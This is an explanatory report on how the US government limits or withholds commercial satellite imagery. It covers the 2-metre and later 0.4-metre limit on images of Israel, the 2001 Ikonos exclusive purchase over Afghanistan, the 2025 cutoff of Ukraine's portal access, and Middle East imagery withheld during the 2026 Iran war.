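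| TripleSat | Britain and China | 2015 | 1 m | 0.8 m | Nearly complete |

The US limit should have followed the foreign market. In its 2006 rule, NOAA promised to review that market at least once a year and publish the results in the Federal Register. Zerbini and Fradley found no published results, only a passing mention of a 2007 review that had left the limit unchanged. They suspected that NOAA lacked the resources, as the number of satellites was growing much faster than its budget. US operators had a commercial reason to complain, but they stood to gain little and risked annoying the administration that licensed them.

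Image retailers had also come to believe that the limit was stricter than it was. In 2017 Zerbini and Fradley asked two US retailers for Pléiades images of the Palestinian territories. One refused, then agreed after some checks. The other insisted that it could not sell Pléiades images sharper than 2 metres, yet offered images from Kompsat-3A, which are sharper than Pléiades images. Neither had any legal reason to refuse. *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020), a briefing by the NOAA official who later reviewed the limit, explains that US resellers need no satellite licence and can sell foreign images of Israel without restriction.

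Google was also cautious and blurred most of the French images of Israel that it put on Google Earth, but left a strip about 1.5 kilometres wide along the Lebanese border unblurred. Zerbini and Fradley suggest that while Google briefly owned a satellite operator, it may have wanted to placate NOAA.

### Two reviews, two answers

The archaeologists wrote to NOAA in March 2017 and received no reply, but its advisory committee's notes from that August recorded that a review would begin. The review took more than a year. According to Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, the archaeologists had gathered their own evidence in two weeks.

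In October 2018 NOAA decided to keep the 2-metre limit. In its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018), the agency acknowledged that foreign satellites were taking sharper images of Israel, but found that very few were for sale and that customers had to apply to buy them and often could not pass them on. These reasons were weak. The French and South Korean archives covered the whole country, and sellers commonly restrict buyers from passing images on, so a test that counted such restrictions against them would exclude much of the market.

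NOAA did not publish its method. EAMENA's *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza* reports that NOAA staff contacted US retailers anonymously and asked how sharp an image they could buy. If so, retailers who wrongly thought that the amendment bound them would have offered 2-metre images, and NOAA would have mistaken the effect of its own limit for the limit of what the world market offered. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but it fits what happened when the archaeologists tried to buy images themselves.

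Fradley then enlisted Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, and one of its colleagues in Washington raised the matter at the advisory committee's public meetings. In June 2019 officials acknowledged there would be another review. Brothers carried it out in early 2020, and this time NOAA asked foreign operators as well as resellers in the United States and abroad. Of the 16 sellers it contacted, five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. NOAA obtained 12 sample images and had each one independently analysed twice to check the advertised resolution. On average, the measured resolution was within 6 centimetres of the advertised one.

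The sharpest sample had a ground sample distance (GSD) of 0.4 metres. That became the new limit on 21 July 2020, when the Federal Register published NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020). NOAA counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries with satellites that could take sharper images than the old limit allowed.

The sample was a merged black-and-white and colour image, and Brothers noted that resellers' processing may have improved the resolution. Kompsat-3A images reach 0.4 metres only after resampling, while a US satellite can record at 0.4 metres directly. If the sample came from Kompsat-3A, NOAA in effect allowed US companies to sell slightly more detail than their foreign rivals.

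It is hard to say how much the archaeologists' study contributed. The University of Oxford's *Scientists call for ‘open skies’ imagery over Israel and Palestine* (2018) reported that NOAA staff had acknowledged the study's importance to their evaluation, and Fradley found Brothers willing to follow up specific points. NOAA did not mention the study in its 2020 notice. EAMENA objects that NOAA attributed the change to market developments since 2018, although Pléiades had been selling such images for years by then. The facts had changed little between the reviews, and a stricter official could still have judged five sellers out of 16 too few.

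### Security and its cost

Israel objected to the change. Amnon Harari, head of space programmes at its Defence Ministry, said Israel would always rather "be seen blurred, rather than precisely", and that he did not think the Americans had asked in advance. Israel Hayom reported fears that Hezbollah and Hamas would use the sharper images to plan rocket strikes on military and civilian infrastructure.

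The limit probably did make this harder at first. Brothers described it as an effective control while most imaging satellites were under US jurisdiction. After 2012 it could do little more than send determined buyers to other sellers. It may still have deterred casual buyers, since most people see satellite images through free services such as Google Earth and don't order their own. But Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel* pointed out that Israel itself was publishing sharp images of the territory it controlled. That weakens the case for blurring the whole country, although a government that publishes its own images can leave out the sites it is most worried about.

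The limit hindered people who had no hostile purpose. Zerbini and Fradley think the amendment was the most likely reason Human Rights Watch could not use sharp images of Gaza in its reports. Al-Shabaka says researchers struggled to document home demolitions and settlement growth, among other things. US companies were limited to selling 2-metre images of Israel while Airbus sold 0.5-metre images, which have 16 times as many pixels for the same area.

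### The limit during the Gaza war

When war broke out in October 2023, the 0.4-metre limit had been in force for three years. Maxar (now Vantor) could record optical images at 0.3 metres, and Umbra and another US company, Capella, could record radar images at 0.25 and 0.3 metres respectively, but none could sell images of Israel that sharp. The effect on optical images was modest. The mobile home that fills 250 pixels at 0.4 metres would fill about 440 at 0.3. Planet's sharpest satellites had a GSD of 0.5 metres, so the limit did not affect them.

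Matt Korda, who studies nuclear programmes at the Federation of American Scientists, told NPR (*The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country*) that a resolution of 0.4 metres was enough to make out events on the ground. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, who regularly works with satellite images, found that sharp images of Gaza were about as easy to get as before the war.

The companies' own decisions mattered more. Planet normally added new images to a catalogue that all its customers could see, but according to Lewis, it began to distribute sharp images of Gaza through a separate folder so that the media could use them and the combatants could not. EAMENA cites evidence that Maxar and Airbus stopped openly publishing images of Gaza in early November. The amendment does not apply to Airbus, which is a European company.

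The old limit also left a gap in the public record. EAMENA counted 12 sets of images of Gaza City on Google Earth since 2004, only four of which were sharp images added after the 2020 change. It counted 93 sharp sets for the old city of Sana'a in Yemen. EAMENA suggests there was little reason to keep updating blurred images. The 2020 notice covers archived images as well as new ones, so operators may now sell their older pictures of Israel at 0.4 metres if they kept the originals.

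### A limit that is behind again

In 2020 NOAA found that images of Israel sharper than 0.4 metres were not "readily or consistently available". Airbus launched its Pléiades Neo satellites the next year, and they take images of Israel at 0.3 metres. EAMENA argues that the US limit should therefore drop to 0.3 metres, but reports that NOAA has been unwilling to reopen the question. Five years of Pléiades Neo images seem to be good evidence that sharper images are now readily and consistently available, but Commerce appears to have published no later finding, which leaves the 0.4-metre limit in force.

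Foreign sales loosen the limit only after an official looks for evidence of them, accepts it and publishes a new figure, and there is no deadline for doing so. Foreign governments can also keep the limit in place by restricting the resolution their own companies may sell, because NOAA does not count images from countries that do this. The licence tiers depend on a similar judgement about what foreign companies offer, so they could also become outdated.

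In 2020, NOAA invited the public to send in evidence of sharper images, and an inspectorate that had bought some could submit its purchase records. It could also use non-US images without waiting for NOAA to respond. In 2014, when US companies could sell no images of Gaza sharper than 2 metres, the UN's satellite analysis service, UNOSAT, used French Pléiades images to assess the damage there.

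## Can a government keep imagery off the market by buying it?

A government can keep images off the market by buying them, if few companies sell them and all of those companies agree. The US government did this with images of Afghanistan in 2001, when only one commercial satellite could take images with a GSD of about 1 metre. Dozens of satellites now take images at least that sharp, and some of their operators answer to rival governments, so no state could easily buy everything. But a government that spends heavily on imagery can leave less for other customers. It can also cut off anyone who gets images through its contracts, as the United States did to Ukraine in March 2025.

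### The Ikonos contract

On 7 October 2001, the day US air strikes on Afghanistan began, an exclusive purchase of satellite images of the area took effect. In an exclusive purchase, a government buys all images of an area so that nobody else can have them. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), the Defense Department agency that made maps and analysed satellite images, bought the images from Space Imaging, which operated the Ikonos satellite. According to AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, the company agreed not to "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" them to anyone else.

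NIMA paid $1,912,500 a month for this exclusivity, as Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* reported. The images cost another $20 per square kilometre, with a minimum order of 10,000 square kilometres, according to *For Their Eyes Only* (Patterson 2001). NIMA's bill was therefore at least $2.1 million in any month when it ordered images. One complete set of images of Afghanistan, which covers about 650,000 square kilometres, would have added $13 million. The monthly fee was enough to keep other customers out, even if NIMA did not buy a complete set.

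The contract covered Afghanistan and a second country, which Patterson could not identify. The second country was probably Pakistan, since Space Imaging's Mark Brender later told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that only the US government could get images of Pakistan and Afghanistan during this period. The exclusivity also applied to images taken since 11 September, almost four weeks before the contract took effect.

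Accounts differ on how the deal came about. Campbell (2001), in *US buys up all satellite war images*, reported that the Pentagon decided on 11 October to shut off access, after reports of heavy civilian casualties near Darunta, and then backdated the agreement to the start of the bombing. Space Imaging's chief executive, John Copple, told AFCEA that his company had started the talks, that it had been discussing volume discounts with NIMA since August, and that NIMA was buying huge volumes of images by 1 October. Both accounts could be true if the two sides had been negotiating for weeks and signed only after the casualty reports.

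### How long it lasted

Later accounts differ on how long the blackout lasted. Kruczek (2026), in *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, puts it at about five months, while Brender said three. Reports from the time suggest that the two were counting different things.

The first contract ran until 5 November, when NIMA renewed it for 30 days. *News briefs* (2002) reported that NIMA let the contract expire on 5 December and decided only in January not to renew it, because "the situation had changed" in Afghanistan. The images stayed off the market in the meantime. A NIMA spokesman had told UPI (2001) that the agency would hold them until at least 5 January. On 26 February, Secrecy News (2002) reported that Space Imaging was offering them to all customers.

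| What is counted | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive contract | 7 October to 5 December 2001 | 2 months |
| Period in which Ikonos took the images | 11 September to 5 December 2001 | Nearly 3 months |
| Time until the images were on general sale | 7 October 2001 to late February 2002 | About 4½ months |

Patterson had reported that the Pentagon could keep the images out of circulation permanently. The Pentagon gave up that right, so historians and archaeologists eventually got the images. But they only became available in February, which was late for anyone who wanted to check a claim about an air strike in October.

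### Who lost access

Space Imaging had been selling pictures to newspapers and broadcasters for $500 each, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *U.S. military takes over satellite photos of Afghanistan* (2001). During the contract, the company needed the Defense Department's approval to release anything. Dawn's *Pentagon blocks news pictures to media* reported that it offered the media two images of the airfield near Kandahar, taken before and after a US strike. They showed a precise hit that had left nearby homes undamaged. An industry insider quoted in Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* called the release a "big wet kiss" for the war effort. News organisations had also tried unsuccessfully to buy images of the area near Darunta, where the Pentagon said it had bombed training camps and others said it had killed many civilians.

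Aid groups wanted the images too. In The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky*, Ken Bacon of Refugees International said that the UN had reported 229 pockets of displaced people inside Afghanistan, but that his organisation did not know where they were. He thought satellite images might help to find the larger pockets, if someone could interpret the images.

NIMA's licence allowed it to share images with coalition forces, international partners and non-governmental organisations. Aid groups, which could have ordered an image of any valley before the contract, now had to ask one of the parties to the war. Several asked the agency for images and for help in reading them, but had no agreement when The Nation went to press.

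### Why the Pentagon bought the images

NIMA had good reasons to want a lot of commercial imagery. The images were unclassified, so officials could show them to new and untested allies without revealing what US spy satellites could do. Using Ikonos for less urgent targets also freed the spy satellites for other work. Intelligence expert Jeffrey Richelson told UPI that Ikonos increased the imagery available to the Pentagon by about 15 per cent. That increase is some evidence against Campbell's claim that the military did not need the pictures because it already had better satellites.

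However, these reasons explain why NIMA wanted the images, but not why it kept them from everyone else. Priority over other customers would have secured its supply. A Pentagon spokesman justified the exclusivity by telling Patterson that anything a news organisation published could reach the Taliban. Campbell objected that pictures of bombed Afghan bases would not have shown where US forces were. A NIMA spokesman quoted in The Nation said that the agency had not acted "primarily to censor" but that censorship came "as an additional benefit".

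The Pentagon could have asked for a formal order under shutter control, but the Radio-Television News Directors Association had promised to challenge the first such order in court. *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (Rowberg, 2002), a report for Congress, concluded that the contract had allowed the government to avoid a possible court challenge. Space Imaging was a willing seller, and journalists had no obvious right to make it sell to them instead. Media organisations called the deal "checkbook shutter control", and John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, which published satellite images, complained that it had the effect of shutter control without giving him or the media "a legal basis for suing".

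A purchase also avoids the rules on who may issue a directive and how much it may cover. Any government with enough money can offer to buy images, including the government of the state being imaged. When NPR asked Jeffrey Lewis whether the Israeli military might buy up images of its own positions, he said that in the military's place he would try to.

### One satellite then, dozens now

The Ikonos contract worked because there was almost nothing else to buy. France's Spot satellites took images at a resolution of about 10 metres, and FlightGlobal reported that the French government had forbidden their operator to sell any of Afghanistan. India and Russia had satellites that took sharp images, but these did not replace the Ikonos imagery. ImageSat, a partly Israeli company whose satellite had a resolution of about 2 metres, appeared to be the only remaining source of reasonably sharp images.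 It sold them about two weeks after taking them.

This near-monopoly was already ending. On 18 October 2001 the US company DigitalGlobe launched QuickBird, which could take images at 61-centimetre resolution, though the company would have none to sell until early 2002. A DigitalGlobe spokesman said that it, too, would not object to selling the government its whole capacity over Afghanistan. NIMA could probably have kept the blackout going, since both sellers were American and willing.

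Keeping imagery off the market by buying it would be much harder now. There were already nearly 50 high-resolution satellites in 2019. BlackSky alone now has 12 small satellites, according to Defense Daily's *BlackSky’s Growth Contracts In 2025 For Second Year*. Vantor and Planet have been launching new satellites too.

During the Gaza war, the defence analyst Todd Harrison told Defense One (*US says it won't tell space-imagery companies to stop showing Gaza photos*, 2023) that the government had bought up images in the past, but that the number of companies and products now made it "complicated and logistically difficult" to buy everything. Lewis also thought that buying every image would be "pretty tough".

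A large government at war could afford to buy exclusive rights, so Kruczek's stronger claim that the idea is "financially absurd" seems overstated. At the Ikonos rate, exclusive rights to 50 satellites over one war zone would cost about $96 million a month, or $1.1 billion a year, before inflation. That is a lot for pictures the buyer may not want, but according to Rowberg, the Pentagon asked Congress for $1 billion for commercial imagery after the September 11 attacks.

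The harder problem is getting every seller to agree. A Chinese operator has little reason to help the Pentagon hide something, and its own government might forbid it. Other operators would have to break promises to existing customers, some of whom have reserved capacity or own satellites outright. If even one company with sharp enough images refuses, other customers can buy from it, and the government will have paid the rest for very little.

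Hiding a single building is somewhat easier. A data centre and its surroundings fit into the smallest standard order, which can cost a few hundred dollars. An ordinary order does not stop the operator from selling the image again, so the state would need exclusive terms. US law lets most operators grant them, and Project Ploughshares' *Tracking human rights violations with no certain access to satellite data* notes that some companies specialise in selling exclusive rights. The state would still have to approach every operator, which would reveal to all of them which building it was worried about.

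Governments still buy up some imagery. Lewis told NPR that fewer Maxar images tend to appear during a conflict because the US government is "simply buying them". He considered this a quirk of Maxar's business model. An inspectorate searching the archive could not tell whether images were missing because of such a purchase, a technical fault or a week of cloud.

### When a government is the largest customer

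In January 2003 NIMA signed another contract with Space Imaging, for images of anywhere in the world. It guaranteed the company at least $120 million over three years, and NIMA could spend up to $500 million over five, according to SpaceNews. The guaranteed minimum averaged $3.3 million a month, well above the fee for exclusivity over Afghanistan. Rowberg noted that no satellite owner in the industry was yet making a profit, so Space Imaging had good reason to keep NIMA happy.

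Harrison described the result as a "soft touch", in which the government only has to ask companies to use discretion. Maxar, now Vantor, replied that it was the "primary decision maker" about which images it released to the public. That is compatible with Harrison's point, because a company can make its own decision and still consider its largest customer's wishes.

The influence this gives Washington depends on how much of an operator's revenue it provides. BlackSky publishes the clearest figures, in the *5. Revenue* note to its accounts. In 2025 the US government provided 43 per cent of the company's revenue, and three unnamed foreign customers, each in a different country, provided 17, 15 and 14 per cent. These three must also be governments, since BlackSky's commercial customers spend far too little. Four governments therefore provided 89 per cent of its revenue, and an inspectorate would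 compete with them for the same satellites.

BlackSky's accounts show that its revenue from the US government, its largest customer, fell by a quarter in 2025, but the company still grew by 4 per cent because foreign governments spent $20 million more. It could therefore survive a large cut by Washington, but it still watches the US budget closely. Via Satellite's *BlackSky’s Growth Contracts in 2025 for Second Year* (2026) reported that management was pleased that Congress had funded the Electro-Optical Commercial Layer, the programme through which the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US spy satellite agency, buys commercial images.

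The US government's share of revenue is less clear for the other two US operators. Lewis describes the federal government as the biggest client of Maxar, now Vantor, but the company belongs to a private equity firm and has no listed shares, so it does not give investors the same breakdown. Planet told investors in October 2023 that its most lucrative sectors for contracts worth over a million dollars a year were "defense and intelligence" and "civil government". Both categories can include foreign governments, so they do not show Washington's share.

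### Priority tasking

Large customers often buy priority as well as images. Copple said NIMA received priority because it was one of Space Imaging's largest customers, and the company called the Afghan deal an "assured access" agreement. BlackSky now sells "Assured" subscriptions alongside its on-demand service, and it also offers priority to governments waiting for their own satellites.

Priority matters because a satellite can point at only one place at a time. Suppose it can photograph ten sites in a region on one pass. If a customer with priority has ordered images of ten sites and an inspectorate has ordered an image of an eleventh, the inspectorate has to wait for the next pass. The delay is minor on a quiet day, when another satellite may come over within hours. In a war, the same customer might fill every pass for weeks, and the inspectorate would get no images even though nobody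 had refused its order.

For other customers, priority has one advantage over exclusivity, which is bought to prevent resale. If the government orders an image of the same site, the operator may be able to sell the inspectorate a copy afterwards, unless the government's contract forbids it.

### Ukraine loses its accounts

NIMA's successor, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), shares commercial images with US allies through an online portal, Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD). Maxar hosts the portal, which has run since 2011 and serves more than 400,000 users, including some in over 55 partner countries. The images come from US and foreign companies, and the US government pays for them through NRO contracts.

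In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports that the NGA then suspended Ukraine's GEGD accounts. A Ukrainian military source told Seyler (2025) that access had ended on Thursday 6 March. Ukraine had used such images to follow Russian troops and assess damage, among other things.

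The suspension did not apply to images that Ukraine bought itself. Several industry sources told Breaking Defense that the NRO had not stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine, and that the Ukrainian government could still buy directly from them for the time being. Maxar said its other customer programmes had not changed. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reported instead that the State Department had prohibited US companies from providing satellite data to any Ukrainian user, public or private. It named no source, and the companies that would have received such a ban described a much narrower restriction, so their version is more likely to be right.

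US and Ukrainian officials met in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, and the US agreed to end the pause. Users told the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi on 12 March that their access was returning, and the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery* also reported this. The interruption lasted about six days.

Maxar said that each customer decides how to "use and share" the data it buys. The US government was the customer for GEGD, and Ukraine had access through the government's account. The NGA could therefore end Ukraine's access without a limited-operations directive, an exclusive purchase or even a request to the operator. It could also cut off the images that came from foreign companies outside US licensing law, because Ukraine was getting those through the same portal.

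An inspectorate that accepts images from a member state's programme would be in the same position. It could lose access to them over a dispute unrelated to the site it was watching, just as Ukraine lost its accounts in an argument about aid and negotiations. If the inspectorate had its own contract with the operator, the state would have to use one of the harder methods to stop delivery.

But the inspectorate would need to sign that contract before the dispute. Lewis told NPR that getting a price can be the hardest part of dealing with the imagery industry, so a new customer that asks for a quote on the day a portal closes may well spend the first six days waiting for it.

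## How were images of the Middle East withheld in 2026?

During the US and Israeli war with Iran, two of the three main US sellers of satellite imagery held back images of much of the Middle East. Planet first delayed its images and then, in April, stopped releasing them at the US government's request. Vantor also restricted its images, but said it was following its own rules and that the government had not contacted it. Planet restored its missing images of Iran in July. In November and early December, news organisations were still describing restrictions on images of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon.

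In April, Planet held back images at a government's request, without a formal order. Such voluntary withholding costs the government nothing, unlike an exclusive purchase.

### From a four-day delay to an indefinite one

The war began on 28 February, and for the first week customers of satellite companies could follow it almost daily. The Columbia Journalism Review recounts that on 2 March CNN published images of a smoking operations centre at a port in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six US service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack. A day later the New York Times published a first survey of damage to US bases in the Gulf. Such reports relied on commercial images, many from Planet.

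On 6 March, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and "adjacent conflict zones" by four days. An AFP report on SpaceWar described the affected zone as running from Egypt to the Gulf states, Turkey and Djibouti. Planet soon lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) quotes Planet's 9 March notice to customers, which cited "genuine concerns of use of Planet data over Iran".

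On 4 April Planet told customers by email that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, starting with those taken on 9 March. It expected to do so until the conflict ended, according to the Reuters report *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026).

| Date | Planet's policy | Images affected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 4-day delay | New images of the Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones |
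| 9 March | 14-day delay | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Indefinite withholding, with case-by-case release | Images of Iran and the wider conflict region taken since 9 March |
| Early July | Access restored | Images of Iran taken since 9 March |

The April policy was backdated to 9 March. Under the 14-day delay, images taken between 9 and 21 March should already have been on sale by 4 April. If Planet had kept to that schedule, it must have withdrawn about two weeks of images from sale. Customers who had already downloaded them presumably kept them.

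### What Planet restored in July

By 5 July Planet had restored access to roughly 250,000 high-resolution images taken since 9 March, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported the restoration on the same day. BBC journalists who analysed the images found damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. They focused on the areas around Isfahan and Bushehr, which both have nuclear facilities. At one air force base near Isfahan, at least 60 buildings appeared heavily damaged.

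The release also showed that Planet's satellites had kept photographing Iran after the company stopped distributing the images. Customers could therefore eventually fill the gap, but they got the images from 9 March almost four months late.

Such a delay matters more for a site under repair than for a destroyed hangar, which will usually look much the same in July as in March. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a reported missile base near Kangavar in western Iran. Planet's images from March showed damage to two tunnel entrances and the road leading to them. Weeks later, images from the European operator Airbus showed freshly dug entrances and a paved road. An analyst who relied only on Planet would probably not have learnt of the repairs until the summer.

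### What is still restricted

What happened after July is less clear, because the evidence comes mostly from customers and the press. On 9 July, *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026) summarised a New York Times investigation which found that the leading US operators were restricting sharp images of Iran and its neighbours. The investigation also found gaps in coverage of Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and Edwards Air Force Base in California.

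On 6 October, the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that for six months "no-go security zones" had prevented it from delivering sharp images of the Middle East and of some places in Europe and North America. It added that the zones had shrunk significantly in the preceding weeks as tensions eased.

Yet in November Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) reported that restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed. The article summarises the New York Times video by Ballinger and Toombs, in which Ballinger describes "a blackout" for much of the year. On 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's restrictions affected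 Gaza and southern Lebanon. On 2 December NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) described the companies as still limiting access to images of the Middle East.

Planet may have imposed new restrictions after July, but Abdel-Ghani gives no dates for them. It seems more likely that the company released its backlog of images of Iran but never fully lifted the restrictions elsewhere. As of early December, US operators still appear to restrict sharp images of parts of the Gulf, Gaza and southern Lebanon. It is unclear how soon they release new images of Iran.

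Some images are still released despite the restrictions. The Jerusalem Post mentions Planet images of an Iranian shipyard from the beginning of July that were in use by the end of the month. Abdel-Ghani's article includes a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September. Other customers may have to ask about each site to find out whether images are available. Apollo Mapping invites buyers to email it the area they want, and then checks whether it can deliver.

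### A request, and one company that says it never got it

In March a Planet spokesperson said that the company's 14-day delay was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government", according to *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, a Washington Post story carried by The Spokesman-Review. Planet said only that it had consulted experts inside and outside government. Its spokesperson did not tell Breaking Defense whether Planet was among the companies that officials had quietly urged to limit access.

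The email of 4 April was much more direct, saying that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" in a designated area (Michigan Public, 2026). It is not publicly known which official made the request or why the existing 14-day delay was not enough. The Pentagon told Reuters that it does not comment on intelligence matters. The Commerce Department, NOAA and the two intelligence agencies that buy and distribute commercial images declined to comment to the Columbia Journalism Review.

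Planet's email referred to "all" providers, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Officials may not have needed to, because Vantor restricts images itself. AFP reported that Vantor had long had a policy against distributing images of US or allied bases. In a conflict, Vantor can also limit who may order new images, or buy old ones, of areas where US and allied forces are operating or that adversaries are actively targeting. It applied these controls to parts of the Middle East from March.

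Vantor's later statement was also slightly narrower. The company told the Columbia Journalism Review that it had received no "explicit requests". According to Рудич, US intelligence officials confirmed that they give companies "guidance" on sensitive areas. A company could follow such guidance and still truthfully say that nobody had asked it to withhold anything.

If Planet's email was accurate, BlackSky received the same request. It had reason to comply, since the US government is its largest customer, but whether it did is unknown. The company did not immediately reply to Reuters in April and declined to comment to the Columbia Journalism Review in May. The radar operators Capella, Umbra and ICEYE's US subsidiary, all of which have contracts with the National Reconnaissance Office, did not respond to Breaking Defense.

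The government does not appear to have issued a limited-operations directive during the war. Around the start of December, Euronews and NEWSru.co.il still described companies as responding to requests.

The request covered a whole region for as long as the war lasted, whereas a directive would have had to be narrow and brief. Customers could do little about it because, as Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* points out, private operators have no obligation to make their data available promptly.

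Operators also had a lot of government revenue to protect. Рудич reports that US defence and intelligence customers provide up to 59 per cent of some operators' revenue. Defence and intelligence is Planet's fastest-growing business and grew by more than 50 per cent last year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Operators had voluntarily withheld images before 2026, including images of Gaza in 2023. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies, which it did not name, to limit the distribution of images of its territory because it feared that Russia would exploit them. Ukraine had no licensing power over foreign operators, so a state can sometimes get images of its territory withheld by asking. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the practice in 2026 was "business as usual", except that the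 public now knew about it.

### Who can still get an image

After 4 April, Planet could still release some images under a new system that it called a "managed access model", according to The Wire's *Trump Asks Satellite Imaging Firm Planet Labs to Indefinitely Withhold Visuals* (2026). Planet said it would release images that it judged safe, case by case, for "urgent, mission-critical requirements or in the public interest".

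Planet says it makes these decisions. Officials may also have some say, since a spokesperson told the Columbia Journalism Review that the company was "abiding by the US government's request" while trying to restore access to as many customers as possible. Planet seems very unlikely to release an image if the US government has objected to it. Public descriptions of the system include no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal.

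No international body or humanitarian group appears to have said publicly that it obtained images this way. The Columbia Journalism Review interviewed people at the conflict monitor Airwars, the investigative group Bellingcat and Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, among others, and its account includes no example of a successful request. Some releases may be confidential. Planet did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre approached it in May, according to the Centre's *Planet Labs suspends access to Iran satellite imagery indefinitely at U.S. request*.

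An inspectorate could probably make a good case that its needs were mission-critical, but it would have to tell Planet why the request was urgent, whereas an ordinary order would reveal only the site. The inspectorate might reasonably hesitate to explain its suspicions to a company that consults the US government about releases, especially if the site belonged to the United States or an ally.

Vantor's exceptions depend more on who the customer is. In March it said it would not delay the images of Iran and other parts of the Middle East that its News Bureau gives to journalists. It added that it had never given news outlets images of US or allied forces. By April it was slowing the distribution of News Bureau images of the Persian Gulf, its spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The Columbia Journalism Review found that most of the images Vantor had released since the start of the war showed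 damage to Iranian sites. This made it easier for the public to see what the United States had hit than what Iran had hit.

### Did withholding protect troops?

US officials and members of Congress fear that Iran could use commercial images to target US forces. According to Рудич, data from foreign satellites reportedly helped Iran carry out deadly strikes on US bases in the Gulf. But restrictions on US companies could not have kept that data from Iran.

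The Columbia Journalism Review reported in May that there was no evidence Iran had used images from any US seller. Iran had its own sources, and it published satellite images documenting more than a hundred strikes on infrastructure controlled by the United States and its partners. Washington Post reporters compared these with older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones, and the comparison suggested that Iran's images were genuine.

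Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that adversaries should not be able to use commercial images for targeting, but thought the 14-day delay had already solved that problem. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment over images of dead schoolgirls and American service members. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar who co-founded the satellite non-profit Common Space, also suspected that the aim was to restrict the public's view of the war.

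Lair's point is convincing for aircraft and ships, which can be far away within a day. It is weaker for fixed targets such as radars and fuel tanks. Iran could find these in prewar images, but would need newer images to check whether a strike had destroyed them and decide whether to strike again. A two-week-old image might still be useful for this.

Some evidence suggests that US images could have helped in this way. In older Planet images, the Post's reporters found ten damaged or destroyed structures that were missing from the pictures Iran had published. However, Iran may have had better pictures that it did not publish. The case for a long delay on images of particular US bases is therefore reasonable, but it does not justify withholding images of all of Iran, or of southern Lebanon.

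General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, doubted that withholding images could achieve much. On 1 April, three days before Planet's email, he said that commanders could try to tell companies what to do, but that being unable to hide wartime operations was "just the way it is". He wanted the armed forces to include commercial images in their war games, according to Breaking Defense.

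### What researchers could not check

Journalists and researchers use the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, as their main example of why timing matters. Missiles hit the school and a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval compound on 28 February, and Iran says 175 people died. CBS News compared Planet images from before and after the strike and found destroyed buildings, apparently inside the compound, and a hole in the roof of another building. The Pentagon at first disputed responsibility, but a preliminary assessment found that the United States had probably carried out the strike.

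Planet had not yet introduced any delay when journalists obtained the early images of Minab. Under the policy it adopted in April, they might not have had them until July. Benjamin Strick, an independent investigator, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, because competing accounts are still open to challenge. Without the early images, he said, the Minab strike risked becoming "a contested claim rather than a documented event".

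Investigators were still able to document damage to US bases after the blackout began. The Washington Post counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. In June, BBC Verify used images from several international sellers to identify at least 20 US sites that Iran had hit in eight countries, according to IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage*. Withholding images therefore did not hide the damage to US bases for long, if that was its purpose.

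These substitutes had limits. Evan Hill, one of the Post's reporters, said that newer Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and removed any doubt about whether the Iranian pictures were genuine. The free European images cover the region regularly, but their pixels are about 10 metres wide at best. In a system that researchers built in 2023 to track destruction in Gaza, the European images could show where buildings had probably been damaged, and sharp US images could help to identify the buildings and the weapons that had hit them. Abdel-Ghani reports that the restrictions hinder this identification.

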